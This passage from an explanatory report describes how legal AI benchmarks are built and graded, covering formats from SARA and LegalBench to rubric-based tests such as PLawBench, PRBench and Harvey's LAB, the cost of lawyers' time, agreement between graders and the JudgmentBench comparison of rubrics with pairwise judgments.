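Guha and colleagues suggest asking models for the best arguments on each side instead of a prediction. This tests something closer to what distinguishes good lawyers from bad ones, but the answers are free text and again need a grader.

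### Answers that are better or worse

Two contracts can both be valid and still differ in quality. Suppose a lawyer drafts two versions of an indemnification clause. One covers more of the client's losses, but the other party is more likely to reject it. The better choice depends on how much the client wants the deal.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues note that lawyers have no universally accepted way to measure whether a contract is good or whether a summary captures the right nuance. Some tasks must also be judged on several qualities. A chatbot for tenants facing eviction should give correct answers, but its tone and clarity matter too, because a flippant reply would be unacceptable.

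Programs also vary in quality: two can pass the same tests although one is much easier to read and maintain. Coding benchmarks mostly don't measure this difference, but their results are still useful because working correctly is most of what a program needs to do. Testing whether a legal document works is harder.

### Case outcomes as a measure of quality

The court's decision is the closest thing to a unit test for a brief, and a program could look it up, but the decision depends on much more than the brief. Suppose an excellent brief raises a weak case's chance of success from 10% to 25%, while a careless one lowers a strong case's chance from 95% to 85%. The careless brief would still win far more often, so a score based on wins would usually rank it above the excellent one.

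A court also decides each case on the briefs it received, so nobody can rerun the case with another model's brief. Guha, Zhang and colleagues add that a brief's persuasiveness may depend on the judge and the opponent.

Researchers have tried to predict court decisions from text, with less success than their papers suggest. Kapoor and colleagues describe a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to do this actually did. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the 12 papers.

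Kapoor and colleagues say the accuracy is low because the available documents may omit important context, judges interpret arguments differently, and the law varies so much between jurisdictions that each one supplies little data.

Published decisions are also a biased sample of legal disputes. Many complaints never reach a decision, and many decisions never lead to a published opinion. Guha and colleagues point out that easy cases are especially likely to be missing.

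### Law that varies by place and date

Even when a legal question has one correct answer, that answer may be correct only in one place and for a limited time. Guha, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto would also show it in Tuscaloosa. Evictions in the United States are governed by both state and local law, so the answer to a tenant's question can differ between counties. It can also change when a legislature passes a statute, an agency issues a regulation or a court decides a case.

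A full test of eviction advice might need a separate answer key for each county and year. The United States has more than 3,100 counties, so one question could need over 31,000 answers to cover ten years. Many would be identical, but someone who knows the law would have to find out which.

Reusing answers that experts have already collected can make this manageable. RegLab's *legal rag benchmarks* describes Housing Statute QA, a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US jurisdictions. Its developers adapted it from a database of eviction laws kept by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. This saved them time, much as reusing programmers' repairs did for the developers of SWE-bench. But the questions are about state statutes, so the dataset does not cover disputes that depend on a county ordinance.

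Tying a question to a fixed date, as Legal Research Bench does, keeps the answer key correct when the law changes. But the question then becomes less useful, because a tenant, for example, needs to know the current law.

Some legal questions are about how the law changes over time or differs between places. In Legal Research Bench, 66 of the 413 questions ask whether a rule is still good law or how it has developed, and 48 ask for a comparison of jurisdictions.

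### Closed formats, from SARA to LegalBench

For years, most builders of legal benchmarks avoided grading free text by limiting the possible answers. In 2020, for example, researchers released SARA, a set of short tax cases. In some, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from the US tax code and the facts of the case, and in others it is to calculate how much tax a person owes. The researchers also translated the relevant statutes into Prolog, a logic programming language, and wrote a program designed to solve all the cases.

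CaseHOLD followed in 2021 and was much larger, with more than 53,000 summaries of court decisions. Judges often add these short summaries when they cite an earlier case. As Guha and colleagues explain, the developers wrote code to extract the summaries and turn them into multiple-choice questions. A model reads a passage from a judicial opinion and picks the summary that best supports it. No lawyer had to write a question or an answer, because judges had already written both in their opinions.

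In 2022, LexGLUE combined seven English-language datasets, including CaseHOLD, into one benchmark. One task is to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state violated.

These benchmarks made it cheap to test new models, but Guha, Zhang and colleagues criticise several of them, including CaseHOLD and LexGLUE, for using tasks that do not closely resemble real legal work. Lawyers usually have to search for a supporting case rather than choose one from a list.

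A closed format can also make a task too easy. Paxton AI, a legal software company, announced that its product had scored over 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha, Zhang and colleagues, the task was to decide whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Even simple models that count words and ignore their order score almost perfectly on it.

LegalBench (2023) was a more ambitious attempt to represent legal reasoning, with 162 tasks and 40 contributors. Guha and colleagues, who led the project, collected small datasets for many tasks instead of a large dataset for one, so that a law professor or practising lawyer could create a task with relatively little effort. They also converted existing datasets to the same format.

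LegalBench's tasks cover six types of legal reasoning. One type tests whether a model understands legal argument, such as whether it can recognise an argument based on a statute's literal wording. According to Hazy Research's guide to the benchmark, *Task organization*, each task includes a handful of labelled examples that testers can put in the prompt. A few tasks require free text, but LegalBench's evaluation code leaves them out.

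Many more lawyers helped choose the tasks for LegalBench than for earlier benchmarks, but most of its tasks still have short answers. Guha and colleagues contrast a multiple-choice answer with a lawyer's written answer to the same question, which would state the legal principle, apply it to the facts and then give the conclusion. If a model only answers "A", a grader can't tell whether it reasoned this way or guessed.

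Nagl reports that Choi and Schwarcz found that using GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions, but not at all on essays. On the US bar exam, one analysis that Nagl cites put GPT-4 itself at about the 62nd percentile overall but the 42nd on the essays.

GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they show that the two formats measure different abilities. Someone who had seen only the students' multiple-choice results would have expected their essays to improve too.

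### Measuring similarity to a reference answer

Another way to score free text automatically is to measure how closely it resembles an expert's reference answer. The best-known metric, ROUGE, counts the words or phrases that two texts share. A simple version of its formula is:

**score = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the answer)**

Suppose the reference is "The client must keep paying the lessor". The answer "The client must not keep paying the lessor" gives the opposite advice but scores 0.93 (14/15) because it contains all seven words of the reference. The answer "Stopping the rent would put the haulier in default" gives the right advice but scores only 0.25 (4/16), because the only word it shares with the reference is "the", which appears twice in each.

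Word-overlap scoring also penalizes long answers. The reference answers in Legal Research Bench average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the third-best model in the paper, writes about 2,320. An answer of that length would score only 0.38 even if it contained every word of an average-length reference.

Experts' judgments confirm that ROUGE is unreliable. In a study of legal summaries that Nagl cites, experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only .13 to .21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare word meanings, had an even lower correlation, at .07. In another study, the model with the highest ROUGE score on analyses of case law also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

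ROUGE did a little better on summaries of Swiss court decisions, but its correlation of .26 was still weak. An LLM judge did no better on the same task.

### What code can check in law

A program can score some legal work well. According to Kapoor and colleagues, a task is easy to evaluate when it has a clear correct answer and the model can see all the relevant information.

Tax calculations can meet both conditions, as SARA shows, and so can many deadlines. In US federal courts, a defendant usually has 21 days to answer a complaint, and a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. If the defendant received the complaint on Saturday 7 March 2026, the 21 days would end on Saturday 28 March, so the answer would be due on Monday 30 March. A program can generate thousands of such questions and calculate the answers, as REASONING GYM does with its puzzles. The program cannot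 decide a dispute about whether the plaintiff delivered the complaint properly.

Extracting information from documents is also well suited to automatic scoring. For CUAD, a benchmark of contract review, lawyers and trained law students made 13,000 annotations in about 500 contracts, labelling clauses by type. A program can compare a model's labels with theirs. People sometimes disagree about the right answer. In one US lawsuit, the parties argued over how much text to black out in the documents they exchanged, and a judge had to settle it. But Kapoor and colleagues consider these disputes unusual, and expect most such tasks to have an answer that most annotators accept.

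Software can also catch common errors in real legal documents. The US Social Security Administration uses it to flag draft decisions that deny benefits without addressing one of the applicant's medical claims. The software needs only the application and the decision, so people can thoroughly check how well it works.

Checking whether a citation exists is particularly useful. Guha, Zhang and colleagues mention more than 120 documented cases involving citations or law invented by AI, and a database search can expose many of these. But they also describe subtler mistakes, in which a tool cites a real source for a claim the source does not support. Nagl raises a similar problem with quotations. A program can confirm that a student's answer contains a passage stating a rule, but the student may have stated the rule only to reject it.

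Lawyers and programmers could translate more statutes into code, as was done for SARA. Someone would have to check the translation, as with conjectures in Lean, and then encode the facts of each case, which can also require legal judgment. In the trailer question, the haulier clearly selected the trailers. If the finance company had recommended the manufacturer, a lawyer would have to decide whether the recommendation counted as selecting the trailers.

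A benchmark can use code for the checks it does well and leave the rest to other graders. Legal Research Bench, for instance, has a separate source check, which an answer fails if any of its links is invalid or does not lead to the authority it cites. About 73% of all answers failed the benchmark, but only 4.3% of all answers met every rubric criterion and failed because of their sources. Even if code could do the whole source check, it would not replace grading against the rubric, because about 94% of the failed answers missed at least one rubric criterion.

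## What does it take to recruit lawyers and have them write the tasks?

Code cannot grade most legal answers, so benchmark builders have to find lawyers who know the field and the jurisdiction. These lawyers must describe realistic work without revealing clients' secrets and write a rubric or reference answer. A second lawyer then has to check it all.

### Finding lawyers who know the field

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, recruited 182 professionals to write questions about law and finance. Everyone who worked on the legal part had a JD, the standard US law degree, or a foreign equivalent. Recruits had to pass a CV check and an internal test, and could write only about topics that matched their expertise.

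That last rule makes recruitment harder, because a divorce lawyer in Ohio could not easily write a fair question about Delaware merger law. PRBench has 500 legal questions on 12 topics, and its questions as a whole refer to 47 US states and territories. Twelve topics in 47 jurisdictions make 564 combinations, so 500 questions would be too few to have one for each, even if they were all about US law.

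Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 practising lawyers and doctoral students for *PLawBench*, a benchmark of Chinese legal practice. All had passed China's national legal qualification exam. The team picked the 17 who best understood the project's requirements to lead the checking.

Some companies already employ suitable lawyers. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, built CoCoBench to test its own AI product. Alexander (2026) reports in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* that more than 100 legal experts contributed. At least one of them was already an employee who edited the company's legal guides.

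### Writing a realistic case without client secrets

Lawyers know their own cases best but usually can't share the files. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. Lawyers also have a broader duty of confidentiality, which generally stops them from revealing information about a client without the client's consent. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha and colleagues) notes that these rules keep much real legal data away from researchers.

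One solution is to anonymise real material. Shi and colleagues used published court judgments, records of consultations and complex cases from Chinese law firms, and removed identifying details by hand. This preserves the complexity of real disputes, but someone who knows the law has to check the edits because some details affect the answer. In the trailer question, changing the haulier's name makes no difference, but changing the date it received the purchase agreement could change the result.

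Shi and colleagues then made many of the cases messier, because clients often leave out facts or misuse legal terms. For example, a client who lost money in an illegal fundraising scheme might complain of fraud, which is a different offence in Chinese law. In the consultation tasks, the model has to ask for the missing information. The lawyer who writes such a task must choose which facts to hide, make sure they matter legally, and write a criterion for each one.

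Another solution is to invent a case around public documents. Harvey did this for BigLaw Bench, which predates the benchmark introduced above. Harvey's own attorneys designed the tasks, according to the company's *Introducing BigLaw Bench*. Yang and colleagues report that the attorneys had previously practised at large US firms. Public documents suit some tasks better than others. Companies' regulatory filings, for instance, contain many merger and loan agreements but few of the internal emails that explain why a party gave way on a clause.

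Lawyers can also write tasks by recreating problems from their own experience. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a CoCoBench task by Jon Faria, a former antitrust partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. In the task, a client has just received an antitrust complaint. Given only the complaint, the model must research the claims and possible defences, then write the client a memo.

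*LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a set of tasks about a fictional law firm, which Harvey released in August 2026. The firm has 46 clients, 266 cases and 9,288 files. Each case starts as a short specification containing facts such as "10% escrow" or "two-year non-compete", which software turns into 10 to 200 documents. The correct answer to a question such as "Which deals had a 10% escrow?" follows from the specifications, so nobody has to read thousands of files to find it. This approach avoids the confidentiality problem, but it works best for questions about facts in the specifications. It would be less help in deciding whether 10% was a good deal for the client.

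### Writing the rubric

For PLawBench, lawyers first agreed on a general framework for each type of task and then wrote criteria for each case. One question is how to divide the lottery winnings of a couple who divorced on paper to buy a home and keep their public housing, but went on living together. The rubric gives 10 points for the conclusion that each person owns half, 20 for the relevant facts, 30 for the reasoning and 20 for citing the right laws.

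In the paper's example, an answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without this rubric and 49 with it. It lost points partly because it left out the couple's reason for divorcing and an article of the Civil Code on dividing shared property. To write the rubric, a lawyer had to work out in advance that a good answer would include both.

PRBench has 10 to 30 grading criteria for each question. Each criterion had to test one thing, be clearly true or false of an answer, and contain all the information needed to judge it. The person writing the criterion first chose how important it was and then gave it a weight from −10 to 10. Criteria with negative weights deduct points for mistakes, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

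Rubrics get longer when each criterion tests only one thing. *LexRubric* (2026), another benchmark with rubrics written by legal experts, separates citing a law, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts. For the trailer question, one criterion could check that the answer cites section 8.2A-407, another that it states that the section covers finance leases to businesses, and a third that it notes that the haulier had accepted the trailers.

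Longer assignments need even more criteria. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests *agents*, models that can search files and carry out a series of steps. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the \$458 million takeover of a fictional software company. The agent has to find contracts that a change of ownership would affect, assess the risks and write a memo for the board. The documents contain nine hidden problems. The rubric has 57 criteria, with four to nine for each problem, on matters such as the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action.

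LAB's contract negotiation tasks also need a consistent history. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which the agent receives a services contract with the other side's latest changes, two earlier drafts, emails about past concessions and the client's negotiating rules. The agent must decide which changes to accept, negotiate, reject or refer to someone more senior. If the rubric's author overlooked a concession mentioned in an email, the rubric might penalise the correct response.

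### Having a second lawyer check it

Shi and colleagues had a second expert review each PLawBench case blind and sent any remaining disagreements to senior experts. Law professors then audited a random 20% of the finished benchmark (170 questions). For LexRubric, three different experts worked on each task in turn.

For PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked whether the criteria followed the drafting rules. Finally, an expert who had not written the task accepted or rejected each criterion. These experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria across law and finance.

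That is a high rate, but rubrics contain many criteria. PRBench's legal questions have about 18 each, so if the rate is the same in law, a typical question would have about one disputed criterion. This has a limited effect on the score because PRBench weights its criteria. LAB has about 60 criteria per task, and a response must meet all of them to pass. At the same rate, a LAB task would have three or four disputed criteria, any of which could cause a sound memo to fail. LAB's actual rate could be better or worse.

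Reviewing a rubric is also easier than writing one. A lawyer who reads 18 sensible criteria may approve them all without noticing that a nineteenth is missing. To test for omissions, two lawyers would have to write separate rubrics for the same task and compare them, which would roughly double the drafting time.

### Hours and pay

PLawBench took an average of three expert hours per question, so writing and checking its 850 questions took about 2,550 hours (N = 850 and a = 3 in the formula from the first section). Divided equally among 39 people, that is 65 hours each, or less than two weeks of full-time work. The benchmark has about 12,500 rubric criteria, so each took roughly 12 minutes, including its share of the time spent on the case itself.

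Shi and colleagues estimate the labour cost at more than 100 yuan (about \$14) per question, which they describe as in line with market rates. At three hours per question, the minimum is less than \$5 an hour, which few lawyers in the United States would accept.

CoCoBench took lawyers and engineers over 15,000 hours combined. Alexander gives the number of tasks only as "hundreds", so the average would be about 75 hours per task if there were 200 tasks, or about 17 if there were 900. Even 17 hours is more than five times PLawBench's figure, although CoCoBench's total includes engineering time.

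One reason is probably that every CoCoBench task has a full reference answer, and writing that answer means doing the assignment. Thomson Reuters estimated that 50 of its complex tasks would take a lawyer six hours each on average. A lawyer writing such a task would need about that long for the answer, plus time to prepare documents and wait for a colleague's review.

A model's answer can also be better than the reference answer. On nearly 40% of those 50 tasks, attorneys judged the answer from Thomson Reuters' AI product stronger than the original expert's. The company was testing its own product, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, when a model beats the reference answer, a lawyer may have to write a better one.

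The total cost depends heavily on lawyers' hourly rates. At PLawBench's minimum rate, the 2,550 hours of work for its 850 questions would cost about \$12,000. The same hours would cost about \$320,000 at \$125 an hour and \$2.55 million at \$1,000 an hour. A builder might persuade an expensive lawyer to accept less than their usual rate, but the lawyer would then give up income from clients.

### How LAB grew so large

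LAB is the best test of whether expert-written legal benchmarks have to be slow to build. Harvey released it on 6 May 2026 with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria. On 12 June it added 500 tasks on contracts. Mercor, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, now lists 1,749 tasks and over 100,000 criteria on its *Harvey LAB* page.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubrics | Legal tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Source |
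|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLawBench | Practising lawyers and doctoral students | 850 | About 12,500 | 15 | Shi and colleagues |
| PRBench, legal part | Holders of a JD or equivalent | 500 | 9,092 | 18 | Akyürek and colleagues |
| LAB, May 2026 | "Expert-written" | 1,250 | Over 75,000 | 60 | Grupen and colleagues |
| LAB, later in 2026 | Practising attorneys | 1,749 | Over 100,000 | 57 | Mercor |

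Harvey could have started the contract tasks much earlier than the five weeks between LAB's releases, so that interval doesn't show how long they took. The company does not give the number of lawyers, their hours or the time from start to finish in its launch post.

It is also unclear how much of the writing lawyers did themselves. Grupen and colleagues divided real cases into the assignments a junior lawyer would receive. According to Mercor, practising lawyers did this and wrote the rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* describes the rubrics of the 20 LAB tasks it uses as "hand-authored". But Mercor is Harvey's partner on the leaderboard, and both descriptions may just repeat what Harvey has said.

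Software helped with other parts of the work. Harvey credits Julio Pereyra with "a novel document and scenario generation pipeline" that helped it create more tasks. It is unclear from the launch post whether the lawyers wrote every criterion for these scenarios from scratch or edited drafts from a language model. Editing a plausible draft could take much less time.

At PLawBench's pace of 12 minutes per criterion, LAB's first 75,000 criteria would have taken about 15,000 hours to write, or four weeks of full-time work for a hundred lawyers. The true figure could be far lower, because LAB's criteria come in groups. Once an author has hidden a problem in the documents and knows how much money is at stake, several criteria are quick to write. At one minute per criterion, the total would be 1,250 hours, which eight lawyers could finish in four weeks.

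These are only illustrations, but they show that lawyers can write different tasks at the same time, so work that needs many expert hours need not take long. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and finding a hundred who can write about common commercial work mostly requires paying them, though some specialists would be harder to find.

Money is a bigger obstacle for most organisations. At \$125 an hour, 15,000 hours would cost about \$1.9 million. Harvey, recently valued at \$11 billion according to the legal technology news site LawNext, could afford that. A university research group would need a very large grant.

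Harvey also had a reason to spend the money, because it uses LAB to evaluate its own product and so benefits from a good test even if nobody else uses it. Few organisations have both this incentive and the means to act on it, which probably explains the shortage of large legal benchmarks better than a lack of lawyers does.

LAB therefore weakens the claim that expert-written benchmarks must take a long time to build, but not the claim that they take more human work than automatically scored ones. Even at one minute per criterion, each LAB task would need an hour of a lawyer's time, whereas SWE-smith needed about one and a half seconds of human labour per coding task.

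LAB's size is also weak evidence of its quality. Harvey has asked outside lawyers to review the tasks and audit the rubrics, which could improve them at little cost to the company. But LawNext cites the legal technology writer Houfu Ang, who argues that open-source projects from well-funded legal companies rarely attract lasting outside contributors. If Ang is right, Harvey's staff will have to do most of the checking.

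### Why each institution falls short

Guha and colleagues argue that no single group in the legal industry has the money, expertise and incentives to produce trustworthy public benchmarks. They call an industry *legible* if the public can find good benchmark results for its commonly used products, and conclude that legal AI is not legible. The consequences can be serious. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Daniel Ho, one of Guha's co-authors, puts the number of legal cases involving invented facts, cases or laws at over 1,700.

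Companies that sell legal AI often have the money and technical skill to build a benchmark, but they want their products to look good. They can choose tasks that suit their product, report only an average that hides its weaknesses, or test several versions and publish the best result. Client confidentiality can also prevent them from seeing how lawyers use their tools, so even an honest vendor may have to guess which tasks are realistic.

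A dispute over one of Thomson Reuters' research tools shows why outsiders need to see the questions. In an academic study, the tool hallucinated on 33% of test queries. The company replied that its internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%. Unlike the academics, the company had not published details of its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from easier questions, a different definition of an error or something else.

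Law firms know what work they need done and which tools they use. But they compete, and a firm that finds the best tool gains an advantage by not telling the others. Several firms could share the cost of a benchmark, but the largest would probably contribute the most and steer it towards their own work. Small practices and legal aid organisations might then learn little about the tools they need.

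Academics have technical expertise and less of a financial stake in the results, but they often lack the money to hire lawyers and cannot see how practitioners use AI. Journals usually expect them to publish their data, which risks contamination. Journals also value a new benchmark much more than another round of results on an old one, so academics have little reason to keep testing new models.

Limited access to legal AI products and legal data is another barrier. Researchers can pay to test most general-purpose models, but many legal AI companies sell only to institutions such as law firms, so a university may be unable to run its benchmark on the products that lawyers buy. US cases and statutes can also be hard to obtain in bulk, because a few companies control the most complete databases.

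Public bodies such as courts, bar associations and government agencies have a mandate to serve everyone, including people who cannot afford a lawyer. Guha and colleagues think these bodies would be well placed to choose representative tasks and include products from across the market. But state regulators lack the technical staff and the money. A federal agency might have more of both, but would find it harder to write tests of state law.

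The journal accepted this paper in October 2025, before LAB existed. The paper describes large areas of legal work, such as drafting briefs and marking up contracts, as having no public benchmark. LAB had started to fill that gap by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

LAB also partly contradicts the argument about vendors. Harvey published its tasks and rubrics, so anyone can check them for bias. But Harvey still chose the tasks and decided what counts as good legal work, which LawNext thinks lawyers should keep in mind. Harvey also encourages developers to train models on LAB, which may produce better legal models but makes high scores on the public tasks harder to trust. Akyürek and colleagues kept some of PRBench's questions private to help detect this problem.

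### Benchmarks for three budgets

Guha and colleagues recommend a different arrangement for each level of funding.

With a large budget, one independent organisation would write the benchmark, test many products and repeat the exercise regularly. The model for this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that has tested facial recognition systems since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and the agency tests them on private data, which makes it hard to tailor a system to the test. A large law-focused foundation could do the same for legal AI.

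With about a tenth of that money, an organisation could coordinate others. Public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, academics would design the tests, and law firms would supply funding and lawyers. Bar associations could give those lawyers credit towards the continuing education that most US states require, which would lower the cash cost of their time. One precedent is MLPerf, a benchmark of computer hardware that universities and large companies launched in 2018. However, firms might take part only if the tasks suited them and they could see the results before their competitors.

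If the budget is ten times smaller again, the best option is a grant for a narrow benchmark. Guha and colleagues would give priority to tools used by people without lawyers, because these people are the least able to judge the advice they receive. A grant might fund a test of how well popular chatbots answer questions about bankruptcy, housing or child custody.

Such a project could be fairly cheap. At PLawBench's pace, 50 questions about eviction in one state would take 150 expert hours to write and check, or about \$19,000 at \$125 an hour. Using them in another state, or after the law changes, would require another review.

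## Why does grading legal answers need several lawyers?

Two competent lawyers often give the same answer different marks. A benchmark that relies on one grader may measure that person's preferences along with the quality of the model's answers. Adding graders reduces this problem but multiplies the hours of grading needed.

### How far lawyers agree

Some of the oldest evidence comes from *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968). Sixteen US law schools put the same one-hour question in their contracts exams, and the professor at each school sent in five students' answers. Every professor graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors rather than 16 and adds that they had no scoring guide.

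The reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, measured as an *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers. The remaining variation, about two fifths, comes from the graders. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the professors gave each answer the same grade.

A German experiment shows how disagreement between graders can affect an individual student. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld recruited 23 graders, mostly doctoral candidates or law graduates with good exam results. They marked 15 students' answers to a mock exam about the revocation of a restaurant licence. Each person graded ten scripts using a model solution, so each script received 15 or 16 grades on the German scale from 0 to 18.

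On average, a script's highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart. One script's grades ranged from 4, the lowest pass, to 14. Four scripts had a failing average grade, but 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

The gap between the highest and lowest grades grows with the number of graders, so it overstates how far two graders would typically differ. Based on the spread in Hufeld's data, two graders picked at random would be about two points apart on average. Hufeld also did not require grading experience, because universities often use first-time graders for such exams. A two-point difference can still decide whether a student passes. In Bavaria's state exams, a third person grades a script if the first two grades are at least three points apart.

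Some graders were consistently stricter than others. Two people in the experiment marked the same ten scripts, and one gave an average of 8.4 points and the other 4.7. The more generous grader gave every script the higher grade.

Nagl has collected agreement figures from more recent studies:

| Answers | Graders | Statistic | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contracts essays | Law professors | Intraclass correlation | .58 | Klein and Hart |
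| German mock exam | Three groups of seven or eight | Intraclass correlation | .50, .62 and .86 | Hufeld |
| German case solutions | Three reviewers | Intraclass correlation | .63 | Nagl |
| Swiss law exams | Three experts | Weighted kappa | .49 | Nagl |
| Thai bar exam essays | Three examiners | Krippendorff's alpha | .36 | Nagl |
| Legal Research Bench, single criteria | Attorneys | Kappa | .64 | Nagl |

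The statistics are only roughly comparable, although 1 means perfect agreement in each. Hufeld's three figures are also imprecise because each comes from only a few scripts.

The figure for Legal Research Bench is perhaps the most surprising, because the benchmark leaves out questions without a clear answer and the graders only had to pass or fail each criterion.

Some disagreement reflects differences of legal opinion. The Thai examiners agreed much more closely, at .75, where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules didn't cover a point, one examiner could reach a defensible reading that differed from the majority's. Averaging their marks might give a grade that matches nobody's view of the answer.

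### What more graders can and cannot fix

If graders make independent errors, averaging their grades cancels some of those errors out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

**R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Here r is the reliability of one grader, k is the number of graders and R is the reliability of their average grade. For the law professors, r is .58. With 17 graders, the formula gives 9.86 / 10.28, or .96, the figure Klein and Hart reported for the average of all the professors. The formula also gives .96 with 16 graders.

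| Graders | Reliability of the average grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | .58 |
| 2 | .73 |
| 3 | .81 |
| 6 | .89 |
| 7 | .91 |
| 17 | .96 |

Reaching a reliability of .90 therefore takes seven graders. Each extra grader helps less than the one before. Going from one grader to three raises reliability by .23, while going from three to seven raises it by only .10.

Averaging does not remove errors that graders share. Klein and Hart found that the average grade correlated .56 with answer length and .25 with handwriting quality. If all the professors favoured neat handwriting, averaging grades from more of them would leave that preference in the result.

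Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may cover more of the law. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades went to students who wrote about the major issues and argued both sides, which takes space. But two laymen also graded the essays in the 1968 study, and their average grades correlated at .63 with the professors' average. People without legal training could therefore recognize at least some of what the professors rewarded.

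A benchmark does not always need a reliable grade for every answer, because its main result is often a model's average over many tasks, and random errors in individual grades mostly cancel out in an average. In Hufeld's experiment, the grades for a script had a standard deviation of 1.85 points. If one grader marked each of 400 answers with independent errors of that size, the standard error of the average would be about 0.09 points (1.85 / √400).

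However, differences in severity do not cancel out if different people grade different models. If Hufeld's generous grader marked one model and the strict grader marked another, two equally good models would appear to be 3.7 points apart. Having one person grade every model's answer to a given task solves this problem, but that person's preferences can still favour some models over others. A lawyer who likes brief advice will favour models that write briefly, and only other lawyers can show how unusual that preference is.

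Having several graders is also important when the result for each task matters, especially with all-pass scoring, where one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole answer. If a lawyer wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to the trailer question, which has 12 criteria, would pass only 69% of the time (0.97¹²). If three such lawyers marked it independently and the majority decided each criterion, it would pass about 97% of the time.

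### How much rubrics help

Much of the disagreement above arose because graders had to decide for themselves how many points each part of an answer was worth. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) conclude that a points scheme makes grading more objective. Nagl reports that the spread of grades in their German mock exam was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

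Markers who use the same criteria may still give different marks. Hanlon, Jefferson and colleagues, in *Exploring comparative marking*, studied the grading of first-year law students' work at four UK universities. According to Nagl, the universities' shared criteria did not make marking consistent without moderation, in which markers compare their grades and settle differences.

Organisations that run important exams therefore train graders on a common set of scripts as well as writing a rubric. They also slip in scripts with known scores to catch any grader who has become stricter or more lenient. Two people grade each script independently, and someone else resolves large differences. Nagl notes that the new US bar exam, NextGen, uses such methods for its written answers. A legal benchmark could be graded the same way, but each step would take more of the lawyers' time.

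### JudgmentBench: scoring answers or comparing them

Lawyers might find it easier to pick the better of two memos than to score each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with JudgmentBench, using the same group of lawyers for both methods.

To test whether scoring with rubrics or asking lawyers which answer they prefer is the better grading method, the researchers needed a separate way to know which answers were better. So they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. For each answer, the prompt requested the same level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work.

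The 30 tasks came from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. The 51 lawyers who graded the answers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one at each level, without knowing which was which, and either scored them with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order in two ways:

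| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | .908 | .150 |
| Win rate | .669 | .542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. For rubrics, this is simply the order of the average scores. For comparisons, it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength, θ, based on how often lawyers preferred it:

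**probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)**

The correlation is 1 if the ranking matches the intended order, .5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of .908 over 30 tasks means comparisons nearly always recovered the order. At .150, the rubric rankings were only a little better than random.

The win rate is the share of individual judgments in which a lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it the higher score, with a tied score counting as half. Guessing at random would give a win rate of 0.5. By this measure, comparisons still did better, but the difference was much smaller.

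The two results are consistent because pooling many judgments magnifies a small advantage over chance. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If that chance is 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

A small panel improves accuracy less. A majority of three lawyers would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 66.9% for one, so pairwise comparison still needs several lawyers. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers.

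Lawyers' agreement on rubric scores was moderate, at .442, but this figure comes from only 206 cases in which several lawyers scored the same answer. Such overlap was rare because each answer had 50 versions at each level.

### Did the lawyers prefer quality or length?

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer came from the higher level, so a program that counted words could have recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did.

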